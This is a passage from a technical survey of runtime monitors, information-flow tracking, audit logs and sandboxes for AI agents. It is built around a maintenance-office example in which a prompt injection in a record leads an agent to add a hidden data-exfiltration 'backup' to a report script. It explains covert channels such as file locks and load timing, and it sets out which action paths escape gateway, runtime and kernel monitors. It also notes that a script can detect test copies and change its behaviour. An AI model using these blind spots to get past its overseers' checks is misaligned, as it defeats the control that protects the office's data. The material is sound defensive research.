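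Agents add a difficulty that ordinary programs do not, because a script's output goes back to the model. One script can read a restricted record and print it, and the model can then copy the contents into a second script that transmits them without reading anything. If the monitor starts a new automaton for each script, the second script begins in Clean and the monitor allows the transmission. The automaton therefore has to keep its state across scripts for as long as the agent keeps the information, including in saved notes. The office must also decide whether returning output to the model counts as a transmission. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, it plainly does, and the agent could then not continue after reading a restricted record.

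Some newer monitors observe the agent as well as its scripts. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a reference monitor that the developer builds into the point where an agent calls its tools. Its rules refer to model calls, messages between agents and tool calls, while classic monitors work with machine instructions and requests to the operating system.

### Monitors that hold back or add actions

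Real monitors can often do more than stop a script. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats a monitor as an editor that receives the actions a program attempts and decides which ones reach the outside world. A *truncation automaton* can only stop the program. A *suppression automaton* can also drop single actions, and an *insertion automaton* can add actions. An *edit automaton* can do all three.

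Ligatti and colleagues require two properties of any such monitor. The first is *soundness*, which means that the monitor's output must obey the policy. The second is *transparency*, which means that if the program already obeys the policy, the monitor must not change the meaning of what the program does. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that blocks every action satisfies any policy that permits a program to do nothing.

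How much the extra powers help depends on when the monitor must let actions through. Ligatti and colleagues prove that even edit automata can enforce only safety properties if the monitor must let each action of a compliant program through before it processes the next, and the program may attempt any actions in any order. If a partial run breaks the policy but a later action would repair it, the monitor has to alter the partial run in case the repair never comes. If the repair does come, the whole run was permitted and the monitor has interfered with it unnecessarily.

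The result changes if the monitor may delay actions. On finite runs, an edit automaton can then enforce any property for which an algorithm can decide whether a sequence of actions complies. It holds back the monitored program's actions until the sequence satisfies the property, then releases them together. If the sequence never satisfies the property again, the held actions never take effect.

Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this with a market where a customer may take apples and pay for them in either order, but may not do one without the other. The maintenance office could use the same method to enforce the rule "every change to a record has a matching entry in the change log". If a script tries to change a record before writing the log entry, a monitor that can only stop programs must either allow the change, and risk that the entry never follows, or stop a script that may have been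 about to comply. An edit automaton holds the change until the entry arrives and then releases both.

Delay works for file changes because the monitor can show the script its own pending changes as if they were already in place. YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built to stage an agent's changes, uses a similar idea. Delay doesn't work for a price request, because the script needs the answer before it can continue. Ligatti and colleagues accept that the stricter timing usually suits interactive programs, and much of what agents do is interactive. Inserting actions also has limits, since a monitor cannot add a login on the script's behalf without the password.

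Even a simple monitor can enforce more if the program is prepared beforehand. For example, if a tool has edited every script to close all its files on exit, the monitor can let a script open a file because the script is certain to close it. The editing tool then becomes one of the *trusted components*, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

### Why no program can judge every script in advance

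No program can decide exactly, for every script, whether the script would ever do something forbidden. The proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. This limit is one reason for an office to monitor scripts as they run.

Call the program Check. It takes any script and always answers correctly, after a finite time, whether the script will change an inspection date. Now take any program A and any input x, and write a new script that does the following:

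1. Run A on x inside a simulator, so that nothing A does can reach the real records.
2. When A finishes, change an inspection date.

This script changes a date if and only if A finishes on x, so Check's answer about the script also reveals whether A finishes. Since this works for every program and every input, Check would solve the *halting problem* of deciding whether any given program finishes or runs forever.

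Alan Turing's work in the 1930s established that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose a program called Halts could. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses Halts to determine whether that program finishes when its input is its own text. D runs forever if Halts outputs yes and finishes if Halts outputs no. When D receives its own text, it does the opposite of what Halts predicts, so Halts is wrong about D. Halts therefore cannot exist, and neither can Check.

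The proof does not depend on how Check works, so it also rules out a language model that judges every script correctly. It does not show how often a checker misjudges the scripts that people and models write in practice, many of which are easy to judge.

A monitor avoids the problem if it can recognise a forbidden action when the script attempts it. A monitor that receives each file access can compare the path with the policy. But if it receives only the command "python3 pumps.py", it has to predict what the script will do, so it faces the same problem as Check.

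The proof allows programs unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite. A program on a finite machine that receives no outside input must either finish or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. A checker could in theory follow the program until one of these happens. But a memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, so a kilobyte (8,192 bits) has about 10²⁴⁶⁶. No computer could work through that many, and an ordinary script can use far more than a kilobyte.

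The office could ask a smaller question, such as whether the script changes a date within its first ten minutes, and answer it by running the script for ten minutes on copies of the records. The result holds only for those records and conditions. The script may act differently on tomorrow's records, and a script can also check the date or look for signs that it is running on copies, then change what it does.

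*Conservative approximation* is more useful. A conservative checker accepts a script only if it can prove that the script obeys the policy. For example, it might require that scripts call only functions from a short list, never build new code from text, and use only libraries that someone has already analysed. The halting problem does not rule this out, because the checker may reject harmless scripts. If the checker works correctly, it accepts no forbidden scripts.

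Monitors can be conservative in the same way. Schneider points out that a monitor for a stricter policy also enforces any looser policy that the stricter one implies. He adds that this can have a serious drawback, since the strictest policy permits no runs. A vendor who reports that a checker misses no violations should therefore also report how many harmless scripts it accepts.

In *proof-carrying code*, which Schneider credits to the computer scientist George Necula, the supplier of a program takes over some of the work by attaching a proof that the program obeys the policy. The receiving computer checks the proof before running the program, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. In principle, an agent could write both the script and the proof. The office would not have to trust the agent, because an invalid proof would fail the check, but it would have to trust the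 proof checker and write its policy in precise mathematical terms.

### Secrecy and hidden channels

The two-state rule is stricter than the office needs. Most price requests reveal nothing about the accident investigation, yet the monitor blocks all of them once the agent has read a restricted record. The office might prefer the rule "nothing the script transmits may depend on a restricted record". A monitor cannot enforce exactly that rule, because a single run does not show whether the script has broken it.

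Suppose a restricted record contains one secret bit, which is 1 if investigators suspect a pump and 0 if not. Two scripts each read the record and then transmit one bit. The first always transmits "1", so it reveals nothing. The second transmits the secret bit. When the secret bit is 1, the monitor observes the same steps in both runs. The runs differ only in what would have happened if the bit had been 0.

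Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, formalize this difference. They call a condition on single runs a *trace property* and a condition on the whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*. Let T be the set of all runs a system can produce. The system satisfies a trace property P if T ⊆ P, meaning every run is permitted. It satisfies a hyperproperty H if T ∈ H, meaning the set as a whole is one of the permitted sets.

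Their main example is *noninterference*, a policy under which the commands of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. A run is acceptable only if the system could also produce a matching run without the secret commands. A limit on average response time across all runs is also a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

A runtime monitor works by blocking runs. Blocking more runs never breaks a safety property, but it can break secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Blocking every run except those that output the secret bit leaves a system that always leaks the secret.

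A program that analyses the script's code can compare possible runs without executing them, though it also has to be conservative. A monitor has to enforce a stricter rule that guarantees secrecy, and Schneider says this is how every monitor of the type he describes works if it is said to prevent information flow. The ban on all transmissions after a restricted read is such a rule, as long as the monitor's definition of a transmission covers every way data can leave.

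Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, explains why it is so hard to run an untrusted program on private data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. The obvious routes are files and messages. The program can also hide information in an output that it legitimately produces, such as the bill for its services. Lampson calls routes that nobody intended for communication *covert*. One example is the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

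In one of his examples, the leaking program needs only permission to read a file. On many systems, a program cannot open a file for writing while another program has it open for reading. The leaking program opens the file to signal 1 and closes it to signal 0, and a cooperating program reads the signal by trying to open the same file for writing. The programs use two more files as clocks, to signal that a bit is ready and that it has arrived. This lets them transfer any amount of data without writing it anywhere.

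In another example, the program alternates between heavy computation and heavy disk use, and the accomplice measures how the computer's performance changes. Other programs disturb the signal, but standard coding methods can still get the message through reliably. Lampson notes that this works with any nonzero effect, however small.

Complete isolation, which bars a program from calling any other program, would close these channels, but the program could not read a file in the normal way. Lampson argued that a trustworthy operating system could block the channels one by one, for instance by slowing a program down so that its running time reveals nothing. He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel, even in a moderately complex system. Blocking them can also take a lot of resources, so he suggested limiting how much data they can carry as a less demanding option.

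Such a limit protects large collections of data much better than small secrets. At one bit per second, a gigabyte of maintenance records would take about 250 years to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key would take about two minutes. An operator who relies on such a limit should keep keys and passwords where the agent cannot read them.

### Why a monitor cannot observe purpose

On Monday, the engineer asks the agent to correct a typing error in an inspection date, and the agent runs a script that opens the record and changes the date. On Tuesday, the engineer asks which pumps are wearing out early, and the agent runs a script that makes the same kind of change. Only Monday's change is authorised, but a monitor that observes file accesses receives the same sequence of events both times. Any rule about those events must therefore permit both changes or forbid both, however clever the rule or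 fast the computer.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It treats purpose as a restriction on information flow, so determining whether an agent has kept to its purpose requires comparing runs. It classes the guardrails on today's agents as execution monitors in Schneider's sense and concludes that they cannot enforce purpose defined this way. It also mentions that Tschantz, Datta and Wing define purpose in terms of planning, and says that nobody has yet reconciled the two approaches.

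The office can get closer to enforcing purpose by recording authorization as an event the monitor can check. Suppose a supervisor must issue a work order before anyone changes a record, and the order is stored where the agent cannot write. The monitor can then enforce the rule "no change to a record without an open work order for it". This rule is a safety property because the violation happens at the first change without an order. FORGE supports such rules, which can depend on the model call behind a message and the approvals that led to an action.

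A work order still records what the agent may do, but not the purpose. If it allows the agent to correct the date on one record, an agent manipulated by a prompt injection could enter a false date there without breaking the rule. The supervisor can prevent this by writing the correct date into the order, but then the supervisor has done most of the work and the agent only copies a value. For open-ended requests such as the pump analysis, nobody can write such an order in advance.

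### The conditions behind every guarantee

A valid guarantee about a runtime monitor is always conditional. For a policy of a kind that the monitor can enforce, it has this form:

If every relevant event goes through the monitor before it takes effect, the trusted components are intact, and the policy describes the harm, then no run violates the policy or causes that harm.

A mathematical proof can establish that the conclusion follows from the conditions, but somebody has to check whether a particular computer meets those conditions. By contrast, a measured result, such as the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier blocked, describes performance on a sample and does not guarantee that any particular run will be harmless.

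The condition about events fails if a script can reach a device or service without going through the monitor. Operators can estimate how often this happens by measuring *coverage*, the share of a system's real actions that the monitor can observe and check. High coverage is not enough for a guarantee, because an attacker needs only one route that the monitor does not cover. The monitor must also be able to block an event before it takes effect, rather than only report it afterwards.

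The trusted components include the processor, the core of the operating system, the monitor itself, the code that reports events to it and the storage that holds the monitor's state. If a script can change one stored bit from Exposed back to Clean, the two-state monitor will follow its table correctly and still let the script transmit the restricted record.

The hardest condition to check is whether the policy describes the harm, because only the policy is formal. Tools can help find mistakes in the rules. For example, *Tether* (2026) lets users describe a bad state and look for a proof that their rules never lead to it. But users still have to think of the bad state, and they could easily miss the nightly job that runs Python files from the report folder. That job could then run a file the agent saved, even though the monitor checked every write, its components worked correctly and no run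 of the agent violated the policy.

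## Where monitors sit and what they can see

Where the operator installs a runtime monitor mostly determines whether every relevant event passes through it. A monitor inside the agent runtime receives tool calls, while one in the operating system receives file accesses and network connections. Each misses events that the other records.

Suppose the maintenance office has returned to its original policy, which bars the agent from the network, and relies on a monitor to enforce it. The engineer asks for the weekly pump report, and the agent runs "report.py", a script it saved earlier. The script reads the pump records and writes a table to the report folder. It also opens a connection to an outside server and sends the records there, because the agent had followed a hostile instruction in one record's remarks to add this "backup". The office could observe this action at four points.

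### One action at four points

The earliest thing a monitor can check is the text the model writes before the tool call, when nothing has run yet. The model may write that it will now produce the weekly report, which the monitor can compare with the engineer's request. This text is useful evidence of purpose, but it may not mention the connection, and a monitor that judges text can only estimate what will happen.

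At the tool call, the runtime receives the tool's name, its input and the session the call belongs to. Here the input is "python3 report.py". The runtime can still refuse the call, but the command does not show whether the script opens a connection, and a monitor that read the file would again have to predict what the code will do.

Wrappers and shells may also alter the command before it reaches the program that runs it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) points out that an agent's record holds only the text the agent sent and the result that came back. The paper checks for changes in between by replacing the final program with a "witness" that reports what it received and executes nothing.

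Listing an agent's tools is not enough to establish what it can do. For *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), a commercial coding agent listed every tool available to it in one session and sorted them into ten kinds of effect. Another 100 tools were not visible at the start, but they added no new kind of effect. One visible tool, a shell, could produce five of the ten kinds by itself. This evidence comes from a single session and relies on the agent's own sorting.

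The connection first becomes visible in the operating system. To open a file or a connection, a program must send a request, called a *system call*, to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. "report.py" makes system calls to open and read the records, write the table, connect to the outside server and send it data. A monitor that watches system calls sees the connection attempt however the script is written. Many Linux monitors use *eBPF*, a mechanism for loading small programs into the kernel. *AgentSpy* (2026) observes agents from outside their own process because an agent's record may omit what its helper scripts do.

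System calls contain file paths, addresses and process numbers, but not the request that led to the call. If two agents share a machine, the kernel's record may not show which one opened a connection. *ExecWeave* (2026) calls this missing link the "semantic-runtime observability gap" and argues that blaming the wrong agent can do more damage than recording the agent as "unknown".

Some kernel monitors only record, while others can block. *ActPlane* (2026) describes one that blocks and then gives the agent an explanation it can act on. On 361 safety tasks, the monitor prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. It increased total running time by 1.9% to 8.4%. It is designed for rules about single events and sequences of events, which make up 45% of the policies in the paper's dataset. Rules about the content of code require other tools.

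The last monitoring point is the network, where a proxy (a server that passes requests on) can hold or drop the script's request before it leaves the office. The proxy receives the destination and the amount of data. It can read the contents of an encrypted request only if the office has set it up to decrypt traffic. When a script changes an inspection date on a local disk, the proxy receives nothing.

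| Observation point | What the monitor receives | What it misses | Can it stop the connection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's text | "I will now produce the weekly report" | Everything the text leaves out | Yes, by refusing the whole action |
| Tool call | "python3 report.py" | What the script does | Yes, by refusing the whole script |
| System calls | Files opened, data written, connection attempted | The request and purpose behind them | Yes, if it can block and not only record |
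| Network | Destination, volume and perhaps contents | Changes to local files, and the tool call responsible | Yes, until the data leaves |

### Measuring which actions a control checks

An operator who buys a monitor needs to know which of an agent's actions it will check. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect and presents a framework for measuring how a control treats them. It also defines eight arrangements of controls, from none to a monitor in the kernel.

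The table gives their analysis for three positions. A *tool server* is a separate program that offers tools to the agent, and a *gateway* is a server that inspects requests on their way to tool servers.

| Path | Basic gateway | Check inside the runtime | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that runs inside the runtime and changes only its memory | No | Yes | No |
| File or network operation by the runtime's own process | No | No | Yes |
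| Program started by the runtime, such as Python | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct network connection | No | No | Yes |
| Request to a local helper program | No | No | Yes |
| Call to a tool server over HTTP, the web's protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a tool server through its standard input and output | No | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a tool server over another local channel | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | No | Yes |
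| Delegation to another agent | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Job handed to a scheduler or background service | No | No | Depends |
| Process that continues after its tool call has returned | No | No | Yes |
| Effect of model output without any tool call | No | No | Yes |
| Request to a tool server other than a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server back to the runtime | No | No | Yes |

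"report.py" takes two of these paths. The runtime checks the launch of Python, but the script then opens a direct network connection, which neither the runtime nor the gateway checks. If the office adds a firewall that refuses all direct outgoing connections, the attempt fails. Toyoda and colleagues count this as "prevented" and not "checked", because the firewall applies no policy to the particular action. Sending the local tool servers' traffic through the gateway as well adds two paths to the gateway's column.

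Every monitoring arrangement that stops short of the kernel misses five paths: the runtime's own operations, local helpers, scheduled jobs, lingering processes and requests from tool servers. Putting a gateway in front of a runtime that already has its own checks therefore adds information about some actions but covers no new path.

One of the five is open to dispute. Toyoda and colleagues class operations by the runtime's own process as unchecked inside the runtime, and give Claude Code's built-in file tools as an example. But some runtimes block their own file-reading tool, as the cases collected by Zhong and colleagues show. The classification seems to fit operations that the runtime performs without consulting its permission system, and an operator would have to find out which ones those are.

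The framework tests a control in two stages. The static stage analyses the control's source code and predicts whether it can check each path, with the relevant file as evidence. The second stage measures what happens:

1. The framework sets up a real agent runtime with the control in place.
2. It attempts one action that the policy must refuse. The test continues only if the control refuses it and logs the refusal, since a control that has not finished starting would appear to miss everything.
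3. It replays 15 fixed actions through the runtime. No language model takes part, so every run contains the same actions.
4. Tracee, an eBPF sensor that the tested control can't alter, records what reaches the kernel.
5. The framework compares the control's log with the kernel's record and classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. If the control claims to have denied an action, the framework confirms that the action left no trace in the kernel.

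Toyoda and colleagues tested two gateways, one from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and the open-source agentgateway. They also tested the permission system and the policy engine built into the agent runtime Pi, and ActPlane, which runs in the kernel. Seven of the 15 actions were calls to tool servers. The other eight wrote files, started programs, accessed credentials or used the network directly.

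Pi's permission system and Microsoft's gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the eight direct actions took effect without any policy decision. ActPlane missed all seven tool calls but checked seven of the eight direct actions, allowing six and killing one program as it started. The eighth, a network message sent over the UDP protocol, went through a documented gap in ActPlane's coverage. By these counts, the three controls together would check 14 of the 15 actions, though Toyoda and colleagues did not run that combination.

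ActPlane's result shows that a monitor can check far fewer paths than its position allows. In principle, a kernel monitor can check 13 of the 15 paths, but only if its developers have attached a check to each one. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions the researchers tried.

The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table comes from analysis rather than measurement. Because the researchers chose the actions, the result of seven out of 15 does not estimate what share of a working agent's actions a control would check. An action also counts as checked when the control made the wrong decision about it. Still, the method lets a buyer compare a vendor's claim with a record that the vendor's product did not produce. This comparison matters because most of the deployed products that Toyoda and colleagues classified are in positions with narrow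 coverage.

### Tether: inferring effects and tracking data

A kernel monitor receives thousands of small events, and someone has to work out from them what the program is doing. *Tether*, from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, describes a monitor that does this by running each command on a trial basis.

1. Tether starts the script on a temporary layer over the file system. The script reads the real records, but everything it writes goes into the layer.
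2. A tracing program records the script's system calls, and a local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. Tether translates the system calls into a few of 11 *abstract actions*, such as read, copy, delete and upload. If a script has read one file and then writes to another, Tether assumes that it copied data between them, even if the new file contains nothing from the old one.
4. The monitor checks each abstract action against the policy and updates its labels, which state how sensitive each file is.
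5. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the layer. For a held network request, it makes the decision while the script is still running, and forwards or drops the request.

The labels carry the memory. Tether's example policy ranks confidentiality as Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret. The monitor's state has three parts: T, the label of what the agent itself has learned; P, the agent's level of privilege; and σ, which gives the label of every file and network address. Write ⊔ for the stricter of two labels and loc(d) for the label of the folder that holds file d. The main rules are then:

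- reading file r into the agent's context: T becomes T ⊔ σ(r)
- copying file s to file d: σ(d) becomes σ(s) ⊔ loc(d)
- writing to file r from the agent's context: σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ T

Suppose the office allows only public data to be uploaded to a manufacturer's website. Uploading file s then requires T ⊔ σ(s) to be Public. The office labels one accident record Sensitive, and everything else starts as Public.

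| Step | Action | Label of summary.txt afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload summary.txt | Public | Allow |
| 2 | Copy the accident record into summary.txt | Sensitive | Allow |
| 3 | Upload summary.txt | Sensitive | Deny |
| 4 | Upload parts.txt | Sensitive | Allow |

Steps 1 and 3 use the same command, so no rule based on the command alone could distinguish them. If the agent first copied the record through five temporary files, the label would follow it to each copy. The two-state monitor described earlier would also have blocked step 4, because it stops all transmissions after a restricted read. Tether allows step 4 as long as nothing has shown the record to the agent. Once a script prints the record, T becomes Sensitive and the policy denies every later upload.

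#### What the proofs cover

Users write Tether's policies in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The researchers proved some facts about the policy language itself: adding a permissive rule can't cancel another rule's denial, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and a denied action leaves the labels unchanged.

They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy that they used in their tests. One is that data labelled Secret never reaches an outside host. Each proof has this form, where Π is the policy, S₀ the starting state and a any finite sequence of actions that the policy allows:

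for every a, the state that Π reaches from S₀ after a is not a bad state

The result holds for runs of any length. A language model drafted the proofs, but this does not weaken them because Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step.

The proof covers only abstract actions, which Tether translates from system calls. If a script moves data in a way that Tether fails to recognise, the policy receives no copy action, summary.txt keeps its Public label, and the policy allows the upload. The paper calls the assumption that this translation is correct the *semantic contract*, and nobody has proved it. The operator must also trust the kernel, the tracer, the temporary file layer, the proxy and the software that runs Lean.

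To test the contract, the researchers generated random chains of file operations, carried them out with varied shell commands, and compared Tether's labels and decisions with the correct ones. They also had a language model try to break the monitor on ten tasks in a small artificial environment. The model succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, which missed *hard links* (second names for the same file), among other things. After repairs, it succeeded in 0% of attempts against the third version, though a different attacker with more time might find another gap.

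#### Results and costs

The researchers replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, one in system administration and one in software engineering. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope and 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited a protected system file without being asked to, and the researchers think Tether was right to flag these. In another 17, commands such as a search of the whole disk opened secret files, whether or not anyone used their contents. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 91.6% of the same harmful runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones.

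Tether's scope included only runs in which every action took place in the foreground and the system could model it. According to the paper, 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other were out of scope because they depended on the meaning of the content, such as malicious code added to a file that the agent was allowed to edit. In a further 36.3% and 71.5%, the agent used background processes or databases, which Tether could only block outright. If these are shares of all the runs that the researchers could replay, which the paper does not make entirely clear, the perfect score applies to about 36% of the first benchmark and 6% of the second.

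The researchers also refined the policy by repeatedly testing it on benchmark runs, so the rate of false alarms may well be higher on work they haven't seen. They give no figure for delay, but report that the tracing program, strace, slowed the experiments noticeably, and suggest replacing it with something faster such as eBPF. Writing a policy can also take a long time. The researchers mention that practical policies for SELinux, an older Linux access-control system, took about five years to develop.

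### Holding actions until their purpose is clearer

Tether decides after each command, which is sometimes too soon. For example, a remark in a maintenance record might lead the agent to save a small "clean-up" script in the report folder. Saving the script is harmless in itself, and refusing every file connected in some way to a free-text remark would stop much of the agent's normal work. The danger becomes apparent only when the script runs and tries to send records out.

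*Transactional enforcement* lets the monitor delay its decision, because the agent's changes stay provisional until someone approves them together, as in a database transaction. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) describes such a monitor at the edge of a small virtual machine that contains the whole agent. Tool calls and scripts both reach the monitor as file operations and network requests. It can release, refuse or defer an action.

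When the agent saves the clean-up script, Kairos defers the write and keeps the file in a staged copy of the folder. The agent continues as if the file were in the real folder. It runs the script, which tries to send out a record, and the policy blocks the attempt. Kairos then passes the deferred write and the events that followed to a person or a language model, which Hempel and colleagues call an oracle. The oracle can easily decide from that evidence to discard the file. Unlike YoloFS, Kairos can hold some network requests as well as file changes.

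How long Kairos can wait depends on the action:

- It can stage a file change or deletion on a copy and discard it later.
- It can hold a request that sends something out if the agent doesn't need the answer yet. The agent receives a stand-in reply meanwhile.
- It must decide immediately about a request that fetches information, such as the price request discussed earlier.

An action that reaches someone outside the virtual machine generally cannot be undone. Nobody can recall data that an outside server has received, an email that someone has read or a software package that others have installed. The office can cancel an order for pumps, but this compensates for the order rather than undoing it. Even fetching a web page can be irreversible, because a script can put secret data into the address it requests. Kairos can discard a file, but it cannot remove the stand-in reply from the agent's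 memory, so it tells the agent that the action did not take place.

Hempel and colleagues separate what the design guarantees from what they could only measure. The design guarantees that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that no outsider can observe a refused one, if the monitored channels are the only way out and the host and monitor work correctly. This holds even if an attacker controls the agent completely. The one exception is traffic to the company that runs the model, which Kairos logs but always lets through. The office therefore has to trust that company with every record the agent reads.

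Nothing guarantees that Kairos releases the right actions. Its policy releases a request if values such as the destination come from a trusted source and the data is cleared for that destination. An address in the engineer's request would pass the source check, but a request using an address from a mechanic's remark would go to the oracle. Kairos traces values by comparing text, ignoring spaces and capitalisation. If a hijacked script encodes the records before sending them, the comparison fails and Kairos may not recognise them as sensitive.

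Kairos reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, about the same as without Kairos. When Kairos was changed to refuse everything it would otherwise have deferred, security was similar but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks. On another benchmark, attackers who adapted their instructions to the defence succeeded in 8.8% of cases.

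Success rates fell more on longer, more open-ended tasks. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of them with Kairos, compared with a published figure of 55.5% for an undefended agent. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their success rate, but those that continued past two or more kept 62%, because later steps often depended on the real result of an earlier one.

These benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers connected Kairos to the simulated tool calls, which have clearer names and arguments than file operations. The percentages therefore measure the performance of the decision procedure and are only weak evidence of how well it would work at the edge of a real virtual machine. In separate timing tests, the real channels added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request. Calls to the oracle increased the number of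 tokens processed by 17.7% in normal runs and 33.6% under attack.

### Blocking in line or alerting afterwards

An *in-line* monitor holds each action until it is allowed or blocked. Other monitors let the action proceed and analyse a log of it afterwards, perhaps seconds later. In the "report.py" case, an in-line monitor can keep every record inside the office. If a monitor only raises an alert, and the script sends ten megabytes per second for 30 seconds before an engineer cuts the connection, 300 megabytes will have left the office.

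The delays measured for Kairos and ActPlane suggest that simple in-line checks add little to the seconds a language model may take to answer. The delay is longer when a second model or a person has to decide. An in-line monitor also needs a rule for what happens when it fails. Kairos refuses a deferred action if the oracle crashes or gives an unreadable answer, which is safe but stops work. In its tests, Tether counted a run that timed out as allowed. If a monitor in real use has that setting, an attacker who can overload it can get past it.

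False alarms affect both in-line and alerting monitors. Suppose an office runs 10,000 scripts, ten of them harmful, and its monitor catches all ten but also flags 4.7% of the harmless ones, as Tether did in its tests. It would flag about 480 scripts, only 2% of them harmful. An in-line monitor would interrupt about 470 harmless scripts, while an alerting monitor would interrupt none but leave someone to read 480 alerts, probably with less and less attention.

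Unlike an in-line monitor, later analysis can use evidence from the whole run and compare it with other runs. It can find, for example, that an agent has fetched slightly different web addresses every night for a month, even though each request looked normal. But it can't guarantee prevention. An office can sensibly use in-line checks for actions it can't undo, staging for file changes, and later analysis to find what the other two missed.

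### What a log needs for reconstructing a run

Investigators can only work with what the monitors recorded. Jin and colleagues give an exact minimum for tool calls in Agentao, their agent runtime. Each event has a type, a session, a turn in the conversation, a time and its contents. For every tool call p that ran, the log must contain a permission decision d, a start s and an end e in the right order:

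for every p that ran, there are d, s and e with d before s and s before e

The end event records success or failure. A call that the runtime refused or the user cancelled needs a decision and a "cancelled" entry, so that nobody mistakes it for one that ran. A start event with no matching end event means that the program crashed, someone stopped the run early or the log is incomplete.

All events in one call need the same identifier, and a call by a helper agent needs a link to the agent that started it. The agent-auditing system described in *A^2E* (2026) also records which operation started which, because a flat list of events loses the structure of the run. Agentao's log is append-only, meaning the runtime adds entries and never changes old ones. Jin and colleagues describe a design but haven't measured how well it works in practice.

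A log that meets these requirements would still miss the connection in "report.py", because it stops at the tool call. To reconstruct that run, the office would need the engineer's request, the script as it ran and a list of the files it changed, as in the earlier case of the altered inspection date. It would also need:

- the record with the hostile remark, as the agent read it
- the command that Python received, as well as the command that the agent sent
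- the permission decision, and the version of the policy behind it
- the system calls that show which processes the script started, which files it read and which connections it opened
- a link between those system calls and the tool call, or an entry that says the link is unknown

The hardest part is linking a connection to the tool call that caused it. Toyoda and colleagues attach an identifier to each tool call, and the control copies it into its log. A direct connection has no identifier, so they recognise it by its destination, which they chose in advance for the test. In a real office, a nightly job might contact the same server in the same minute, and investigators would have to trace which process started which to tell the two connections apart.

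Running the script again is a poor substitute for a complete log. The records may have changed, the outside server may respond differently, and the second run could send the data out again. A complete log is also a risk, because it contains the accident records the agent read and any password a script printed. Jin and colleagues advise protecting such logs as sensitive data.

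## Isolating code and limiting what it can reach

Unlike a monitor or a log, isolation works even if no person or rule recognises the harmful event. Suppose the maintenance office runs the agent's scripts in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach, and supplies the maintenance records as a read-only copy. The pump script with the eight extra lines then can't change the inspection date, even if nobody has noticed those lines. The same would be true if the code that changes the date were hidden in a library.

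Let R be the set of actions that the sandbox permits, such as reading any pump record and writing any file to the report folder. If the sandbox works correctly, then for every program p that runs inside it:

every action that p completes is in R

The worst damage a script can do in a sandbox is the worst that any sequence of the allowed actions can do. An office that sets up the sandbox can work out this limit by studying the actions it chose to allow, without studying scripts it didn't write. A detector gives a weaker guarantee. If it misses 5% of harmful scripts, an average of 50 in every 1,000 harmful scripts get through. The sandbox puts the same limit on the thousandth script as on the first, provided that the earlier ones left nothing behind.

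Isolation also allows a permitted action regardless of its purpose. For example, a script that is allowed to write to the report folder can write a false report there.

The line between isolation and monitoring isn't perfectly sharp. An operating system that refuses a write also checks an action when the script attempts it, much as Anderson's reference monitor does. But the rule is short, the office fixes it in advance, and it doesn't depend on what the script did earlier or why. (The US Department of Defense also uses the name "AI sandbox" for a programme that concerns experimentation.)

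### Four kinds of sandbox

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the *host*, the computer they run on. This affects what happens when a script tries to open a maintenance record.

Under *process restrictions*, the script runs as an ordinary program on the host, and its request goes to the host's kernel. Before the script starts, the runtime sets kernel-enforced limits on which folders the script may open, which system calls it may make and how much memory it may use. The script can't lift these limits, which also apply to any program it starts. They add very little delay, since the kernel would have handled the request anyway. They are hard to write because the same machine also holds other people's files and programs, and the office has to allow what Python needs without allowing too much.

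In a *container*, the kernel gives the script its own view of the computer, with separate folders, running programs and network connections. Most of the host's files don't appear in this view, so the script can't request them. However, the script's requests still go to the host's kernel, which also serves every other container on the machine. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a bug in the code behind any permitted one may let the script take control of the kernel, and therefore of the host and all its containers.

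A *user-space kernel* is a second kernel placed between the script and the host's kernel. The best-known example is Google's gVisor, which runs as an ordinary program. When the script makes a Linux system call, gVisor handles most of it itself and sends the host's kernel only a limited set of requests. To break out, an attacker usually needs one flaw in gVisor and another in the host. This extra step slows down system calls, and some software fails because gVisor doesn't reproduce every feature of Linux.

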